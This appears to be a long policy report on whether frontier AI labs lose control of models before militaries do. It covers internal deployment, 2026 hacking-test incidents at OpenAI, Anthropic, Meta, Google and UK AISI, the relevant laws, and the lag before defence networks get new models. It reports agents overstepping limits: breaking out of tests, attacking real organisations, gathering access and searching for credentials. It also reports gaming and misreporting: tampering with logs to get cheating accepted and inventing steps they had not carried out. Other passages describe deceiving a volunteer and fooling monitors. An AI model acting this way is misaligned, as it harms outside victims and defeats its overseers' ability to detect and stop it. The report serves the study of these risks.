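The government can avoid some of the limits on federal pay by hiring contractors. Private organisations already run Livermore and the other nuclear weapons laboratories, whose scientists are not on the federal pay scale. A classified AI laboratory could work the same way and pay much more. It would still have to recruit from a few AI companies, and its staff would have to give up publishing and probably accept much lower pay.

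### Could a programme be hidden?

Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 projects that aimed at AI with broad, human-like abilities, and a 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72. Few had any identifiable military connection, which was usually a research grant from an American defence agency to a university group, although the 2017 list also included a project at Singapore's national defence laboratory. Both surveys relied on public information, so they could not have found a secret programme. Many of the projects were small academic efforts with no prospect of competing today.

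The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence and publishes little beyond the totals. The hardware for xAI's Colossus supercomputer cost about $7 billion, so an intelligence agency could probably have paid for a copy without the public noticing.

A defence agency might have hidden the chips as well. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply, the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 12 to 17 million. A secret purchase of 200,000 would be 1 to 2 percent of that, well within the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimate for a single lab. Electricity is harder to conceal. Colossus needed 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 homes, and a site of that size shows up in satellite images and in the local utility's plans. But there are now many such sites, and an agency could avoid building its own by renting halls inside a commercial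 data centre.

A secret machine the size of Colossus is possible, but that was the leading size in March 2025 and has since fallen far behind, which weakens the hidden-programme theory. Epoch AI points out that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. A secret programme would have to repeat many of those experiments or obtain their results, so the cost of one run is a poor guide to the cost of catching up.

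If a secret programme needed a million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than Anthropic had at the end of 2025, it would take 6 to 9 percent of the world's AI chips at that date. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, it would also need about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for more than 850,000 American homes. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would all have to know something about it. Secrecy agreements might keep them quiet for a while, but competitors waiting for the same chips would have reason to ask where they had gone. A programme small enough to hide easily would probably be behind the labs, unless it had much better methods.

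A secret military programme would also need people, probably several hundred of them. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, released in 2023, list more than 200. When that many researchers drop out of public view, their absence can reveal the programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would reveal less today because frontier labs already leave much of their research unpublished, but former colleagues would still notice if dozens of well-known researchers left for jobs they couldn't describe.

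The Pentagon's conduct is further evidence against a secret lead. In the January memo it demanded quick access to companies' newest models and planned to draw on "hundreds of billions" of private investment in computing. A department with better AI of its own would have less reason to do either. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the memo has a classified annex and an intelligence agency could run a programme that few people in the Pentagon knew about.

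In an emergency, a state might openly buy or seize computing capacity. Buying it fast would be difficult even for a rich government. Chittum quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and the company cut its spending forecast partly because suppliers were delivering capacity late. Seizure could be faster if the government had the legal power to remove other customers from working machines.

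Even then, the army would have computers but no frontier model, and training one would take months and an experienced team. A government willing to go that far would do better to take a model that a lab had already trained. The army could then have the model before the public did, but the dangerous capability would still have existed first in the lab.

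## Use of new models inside companies before release

Premise 2 is that frontier labs use new models for real work before anyone else has them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published several long accounts of what its models do inside the company. Outsiders know less about the other labs, although METR's study also covered agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI.

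### The work and the access

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes a developer's own research or infrastructure. These tasks include AI research and engineering, generating training data, testing models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that train and run models.

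Coding is the best documented internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. In August, Anthropic said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Models also help run experiments. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

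The broadest description of internal use is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used it for research, model training, security and building safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. It could often complete tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, but it was not fully reliable.

Such work requires access that customers' models don't get. Kwon and Casper explain that a company meters and logs outside users' activity and limits what the model can reach. Inside the company, a model may read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees can change its instructions, and some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls. Anthropic still concluded that the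 model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, so limits on access could not rule any of them out.

A misaligned model that helps to build its successor could also pass on its faults by generating the successor's training data, which is how the misalignment cycle that Apollo Research describes would begin. A model in a product can't do this kind of damage. If a customer's coding assistant writes bad code, the developer can train the fault out of the next version. Anthropic lists poisoned training data among six routes to serious harm. The others are holding back effort on safety research, sabotaging that research, planting backdoors in code, escaping with its own weights, and running persistently inside the company without permission.

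Each of these could happen only if the model attempted it and succeeded. In April, Anthropic judged the combined risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

### One day of checks

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours limiting it to a small group and keeping it out of the tools that let it act on the company's computers.

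Before Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February, a team ran about a dozen checks at once. The team replayed a week of real coding requests, repeated an automated audit while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals, but the model sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

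The check missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including some in which early versions searched for passwords and other credentials. It admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it deployed them. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which automated tests reproduce badly. A small group of testers also could not cover the variety of work in a whole company.

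Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal, and it thinks the risk was manageable. But the company learned how the model behaved only after it was already in use on the company's network.

Other companies' practices have varied. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, one company said that outside safety tests finished before it deployed a model broadly inside the company, and another said that they finished afterwards. One had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI said that a model with "Critical" capability, the top level in its safety framework, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not the company released it. OpenAI had no such model at the time.

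### How long the internal period lasts

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists several periods of internal use before release, and Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* adds one for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The figures measure slightly different things.

| Model | Time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 6 months | Internal use and safety testing before public launch |
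| o1 | 10 months | How long OpenAI kept the model secret |
| GPT-5 | At least 3 weeks | Outside testers' access before launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 weeks | Wide internal use before selected partners got the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15 weeks | Wide internal use before the first general release of a Mythos-level model |
| Model 2 | No planned end | Heavy internal use, with no plan to release |

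The 15 weeks end on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos, but certain requests about copying the model, hacking, biology and chemistry go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities in June, but not unrestricted use of the most dangerous ones.

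Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and evaluation. This may be true of GPT-5, but it isn't true of Mythos Preview or Model 2.

These figures support premise 2, with a small qualification. Outside testers, including government organisations, had access to Mythos Preview before its announcement, but only to examine it, not to use it for their own work.

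But six weeks is a short lead. If a defence ministry had been among the April partners, it would have had the model nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, and its access lag would have been negative. After that, the lab's lead over the army would have depended almost entirely on the integration lag.

### Model 2 and the August risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 more than any other model. It was the company's most capable model, and customers could use it too. By mid-July, the cut-off date for the company's August 2026 Risk Report, staff were relying heavily on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, which no customer could buy.

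Model 2 seems to be better at Anthropic's own work than at most other things. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which he equates to about a month of progress. He suggests that Anthropic may be keeping it internal because it is too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic, however, told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it never intends to release.

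The same report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in tests of hacking ability. So the higher rating doesn't mean Anthropic had found a model with hidden aims. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability.

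Zvi accepts the overall rating but doubts some of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. He replies that many of Anthropic's test runs had unintended internet access, which the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

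The sources are anonymous and Mills gives few details of the tests, so it is hard to judge how serious the failures were. There is better public evidence that the companies hold stronger models than they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but the strongest models would still be running inside the labs, where control is likely to fail according to the labs-first argument. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

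### Apollo Research's argument

In April 2025, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded from AI companies' incentives that more and more of the most advanced systems would stay inside those companies, possibly for as long as the systems were in use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a lab gains more from automating their work than from automating almost anything else. A lab that does this first can use the better models that result to extend its lead. It then has a reason to sell less, because its competitors could use whatever it sells.

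They feared that a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues misaligned goals. This is close to the misalignment cycle. They also feared that the company itself, or a few people in it, could acquire enough power to threaten democratic institutions while the public knew little about its systems.

Model 2 fits the prediction about internal-only systems, but the proposed motive is less well supported. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it did not mention competitors in its stated reasons for keeping Model 2 internal.

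Labs also have a strong incentive to sell access to their new models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that labs recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A lab that kept all its best models to itself would need some other way to pay for them.

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict which employees can use the strongest systems, set up two internal bodies to supervise deployment, and share safety information with selected government agencies. They also observed that most of these concerns would remain if a company merged with a government project. An army that trained its own frontier model would also deploy it internally, probably with more secrecy.

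### The dispute over delaying release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally good tool. This staged release is hard to fault as a defence against hackers.

AI Futures argues against delaying public release in *Beware delaying public deployment*, because a delay usually doesn't affect training or internal use. The company keeps improving its models while the public, most researchers and most of government see only older ones. This gives outsiders less time to understand each advance and leaves fewer people with access to the most powerful tools. AI Futures thinks that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefit of a full release.

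The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that the attacker's advantage may be especially large for biological weapons. Release also helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. It tentatively recommends that companies delay release only if they also slow development and internal use, and that they release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research.

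Mythos Preview is a difficult case for that last proposal. The worst incidents occurred with early versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. Had it released those versions first, customers would have encountered the faults on their own computers. AI Futures acknowledges that internal use can help a company judge how well a model is aligned, but would prefer that companies first use new models for work less sensitive than AI research.

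Developers could tell outsiders more about their internal models without putting dangerous ones on sale. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report which tasks these models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

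### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Their main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
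| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably, by interpretation |
| Regular reporting | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | A general safety framework; detailed reports for models "placed on the market" |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

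Both American laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until release. The developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Heavy daily use of a model like Model 2 would presumably qualify, but a company could dispute whether a month of trials by a few teams does.

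Europe's Act may cover a company's internal use of its models, depending on how several provisions fit together. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. On this reading, most internal models would qualify, because staff connect them to tools and company data. Delaney and colleagues more cautiously describe the Act as only arguably covering internal use. The code explicitly defines "use" to include use by the company itself, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

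The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If this exemption covered commercial AI research, it would exclude most of what worries Apollo Research. Kwon and Casper read it more narrowly. On their reading, it would cover, for example, a deliberately misaligned model that scientists build to study misalignment, but not a model that speeds up commercial product development. A separate exclusion for research and testing applies only before a system goes into service. A company might call an internal model "exploratory" and claim one of these exemptions, but the claim would be weak once the model was writing production code. These boundaries were still untested when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026.

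Most of the rules assume that a product stays roughly the same between reviews, but an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have had to report any of them separately.

Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which models exist. Customers and independent researchers examine released models, but outsiders see internal ones only if the company allows it. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state's law provides for independent checks of their accuracy. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California protects employees who report dangers,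 but New York's law has no equivalent. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

AI Futures worries that laws requiring a company to complete a public report before releasing a model could even widen the gap between internal and public models, because the company can keep using the model internally while it prepares the report.

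## Failures of control recorded so far, and where they happened

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an outside test of the third premise, that use inside a company is enough for people to lose control of a model. It assessed the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works). The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. Because METR assessed whole companies, not particular models, it didn't have to wait for a release.

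### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means (whether agents were able to do serious harm), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards).

When progress was easy to check, the agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

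To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. In early 2026 the best models still needed written reasoning for hard problems, so they could not easily keep such notes hidden. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for those models to beat.

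METR judged that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR admits weaknesses in its arrangement with the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it. They could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not need, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These weaknesses would tend to make the report more favorable to the companies, so they cast more doubt on the reassuring half of the finding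 than on the worrying half.

### The incidents disclosed from July

Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, described in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). All these cases arose in tests of how well a model can hack. Irregular, a security firm, built the tests that went wrong at Anthropic and Meta.

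| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Its own tests, July 2026 | Four tests built by Irregular, the earliest in January 2026 | A test built by Irregular |
| Was the model released? | The main one was never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale, played a smaller part | Three were versions of commercial models, tested before release; one was a research model not meant for release | Muse Spark 1.1, tested before release |
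| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Three organisations, and others in the January incident | One unnamed company |
| Time unnoticed | 11 days | About seven months in the longest case | Unclear |
| Response | Ended the tests, locked away the main model, paused some training | Stopped all hacking tests, notified those affected, brought in METR | Opened an investigation |

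The OpenAI case matters most for the labs-first argument because of the model involved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. No army was waiting to use it, and OpenAI never intended to sell it, so a safety check at release would never have covered it.

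The 11 days run from 8 July, when the agents regained access to the internet, to 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate. By then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because an internal team had seen an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, almost eight weeks before that alert. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, engineers made repairs without understanding how the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed two days later.

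OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the July alert and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI has since centralised its incident response. It also requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought when training or tests give powerful models access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

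METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, took part in the unauthorised activity. The investigators covered only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to examine that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June, as well as 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The public depends on OpenAI's account of these events.

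Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular had left the test machines connected. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise.

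Anthropic (2026) later reversed its view in a longer assessment, concluding that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model did stop by itself in the original episode once it identified its target as real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

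The same assessment added the fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. This is fairly strong evidence that such events were rare at Anthropic, at least those its search could detect.

Meta said much less. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive about an "autonomous attack" and asked how the company contained its models and who had authorised weaker safeguards during tests. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, stressed that people had mistakenly connected the model to the internet, and that it had not escaped. Both descriptions can be true, because people gave the model internet access and it then attacked a real company without anyone telling it to.

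In September, it emerged that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during security tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular also ran these tests, which took place in May, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Because the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same contractor, they are not three independent signs that labs cannot contain their models, and may largely reflect that contractor's failings. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got through controls that the company had tested and believed to be sound.

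### A count from a government tester

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer who maintains a public software project, but the volunteer turned the agent down. AISI found no resulting harm.

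These numbers don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no permitted solution. But in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise within the rules.

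AISI's monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The incident took place in a civilian state institution, with models that private companies had supplied. An armed force with the same kind of privileged access could have had the same trouble without building its own model or connecting one to a weapon.

### Testing and ordinary use

Nearly all of these failures happened while people were testing models. This fits the conclusion that control fails first in civilian hands, but it is weaker support for premise 3, which is about models doing real work. Apollo Research describes the 2026 incidents as beginning in internal deployment, which is true only if "internal deployment" includes tests. At OpenAI the trouble began even earlier, during training, when agents first left messages for one another in May.

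There is less evidence from ordinary work. The clearest comes from the early versions of Mythos Preview that searched for passwords while working for Anthropic's staff. In a milder case at Meta in March, an agent gave an employee bad technical advice, and for almost two hours other employees could see data they weren't authorized to see (Bonifield, 2026, *Meta rogue ai agent security incident*). This report classes that as an accident because nobody lost the ability to stop the agent.

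The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had documented 44 incidents by the time of the Hugging Face investigation. In these incidents, agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Most of them may not have come close to a loss of control, and the figure doesn't show how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

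### Were these losses of control?

By the definition adopted from Bengio and colleagues, none of these incidents was a full loss of control. OpenAI's agents acted without its knowledge for 11 days, but they were running in tests that OpenAI had started and could end. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests within about a day. By the looser definition from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI arguably lost control for a while, since it failed to prevent an outcome that nobody wanted. But it failed mainly because it did not know what the agents were doing, and they never resisted an ordered shutdown.

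It wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense either, because OpenAI had permitted these runs, though not the cooperation between the agents. Still, the agents kept a large operation going for days without OpenAI noticing, which METR had thought difficult a few months earlier. They may have gone unnoticed more because of OpenAI's limited monitoring than because of their stealth, since its chain-of-thought monitors were not switched on for these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

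Lowered safeguards explain much of the rest. Companies remove filters in such tests to find out the most a model can do. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. That is a reason not to expect the same behaviour from a commercial chatbot, but it is less reassuring about armies, because a military hacking unit would also want a model that doesn't refuse to hack.

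The models' goals were also narrow. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with each other in July came from a set that none of the company's models had solved. Many had already got the answer by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly assumed the grader would require more. Anthropic, too, found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

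Anthropic's cases are borderline under the definition of misalignment used here, because the models pursued the goals they were given by means that Anthropic would have forbidden. OpenAI's cases are closer to misalignment. Some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group, and Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted. Other agents refused to take part. A system with worse aims would also need access and information, though none of this was a plan to seize power.

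Monitoring may be easier to mislead than METR's spring assessment implied. When Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch the behaviour.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. One of the independent investigators, writing as an individual in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says it might be the last such warning. Nobody can know that yet, and the companies have tightened their tests since. The incidents show that a frontier lab's most capable agents can have enough time to do serious damage before the lab notices what they are doing. This makes premise 3 more plausible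 than it was in the spring but does not establish it.

### Why there is no military equivalent on record

No armed force has publicly reported a general-purpose model escaping its limits in this way. The publicly known military failures, such as the Patriot shootings, involved older and much narrower automation. This lack of reports is weak evidence for the labs-first argument.

One reason is secrecy. Outsiders helped to expose several of the civilian incidents. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. The Wall Street Journal first reported Google's incident, four months after it happened. An agent that misbehaved inside a classified network would usually have no outside victim to go public. If it broke into a foreign computer, the victim might well blame human hackers working for the state that deployed it, and the army would have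 little reason to correct the mistake. The victim might also not notice the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected its models' attacks.

Armed forces also appear to run far fewer autonomous agents than the labs. Much of the known use of the Pentagon's chatbots is for paperwork, although US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening operations in Iran. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. If, for illustration, an army had carried out 10,000 similar runs with the same risk in each, it would have had about an 80 percent chance of seeing no incidents. At AISI's rate, it would have seen hundreds. The rate depends so much on the setup that nobody can estimate a military rate from civilian figures.

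Even for companies, the legal duty to tell the public about such failures is patchy. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. Much of what is known about 2026 comes from detailed accounts that companies chose to publish under pressure from the press, legislators and each other's disclosures. Companies can also stay quiet for a long time, as Google did.

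Incident-reporting laws cover companies that develop or supply AI, and don't require an army to report what happens when it uses a model. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An armed force might investigate an incident thoroughly and report it to ministers or a closed parliamentary committee without the public hearing about it. Armed forces have no public equivalent of the tally METR keeps for the labs, which is possible partly because companies report some incidents to METR privately.

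The lack of reported military incidents is some evidence against very large failures, because a military system that started a war or disabled a country's power supply would be hard to hide, even where the law didn't require disclosure. It is much weaker evidence against events on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. Armies also receive new models late, so one would expect few military incidents by the end of 2026 whether or not military use later proves more dangerous.

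## How long defence networks wait for a new model

Armed forces still get frontier models after the labs do (premise 4), but the wait in the United States has become much shorter. GPT-4 had been public for 420 days when Microsoft announced that the model was running on a top-secret cloud for the Pentagon. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds in 35 days. Connecting a model to the systems that armed forces use to plan and fight takes longer, and the dates of those connections are much harder to find.

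### How a model gets approved

An officer can't paste a sensitive supply plan into the public version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's ordinary servers aren't approved to hold it. The first step in accreditation is therefore for a cloud company to host the model in separate data centres, or in an isolated part of its ordinary ones, that meet the government's rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs such a region, called GovCloud. AWS keeps all data there in the United States, has US citizens operate the machines, and says that neither its own staff nor the model's developer can read users' prompts.

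The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages much of the Pentagon's computing, then reviews the hosted service and decides which Impact Level it meets. IL4 is just below IL5. IL6 and IL7 are the classified levels. IL6 covers data up to secret, and IL7 covers what Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes as highly restricted data. Top-secret clouds must also satisfy a separate directive from the intelligence agencies, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025).

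DISA's approval doesn't by itself let anyone use the model. *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5* (wesand, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee, says the approval lets each part of the department authorise the service. This further step, the authority to operate, is an official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system. An application built on an approved cloud inherits the cloud's approvals, so the process needn't start from scratch. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) test a model's security before it joins the GenAI.mil portal.

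Classified clouds are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, so a company can't serve a model to them from its own data centre. It has to install a copy of the model on chips inside the network, and another for each new version. Nextgov's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reports that Microsoft worked on this for about 18 months, so the company must have started before GPT-4 was public.

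Microsoft finished deploying GPT-4 for Pentagon use in May 2024, but the Pentagon still had to accredit it. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, wouldn't predict when that would happen because the government controlled accreditation (DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024)).

An approved cloud can also lack the model its users want. Google announced that its air-gapped cloud had gained IL6 authorisation in May 2025 (Palmer, 2025). The following year, Google and the Pentagon were still negotiating over Gemini's use in classified settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026). They had to agree on which chips Google would install, and Google wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

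### The record since GPT-4

The table shows when each model was first announced as available on American defence networks, with the number of days after its public release in brackets. A dash means the information is not in the public record.

| Model | Public release | Unclassified (IL4/IL5) | Secret (IL6) | Top secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | – | 7 May 2024, for testing (420) |
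| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 23 May 2025 (436) | 7 November 2024 (239) | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 3 September 2024 (113) | Early February 2025 (about 270) | 16 January 2025 (248) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 20 June 2024 | 23 May 2025 (337) | 7 November 2024 (140) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | – | – | 13 January 2025 (83) |
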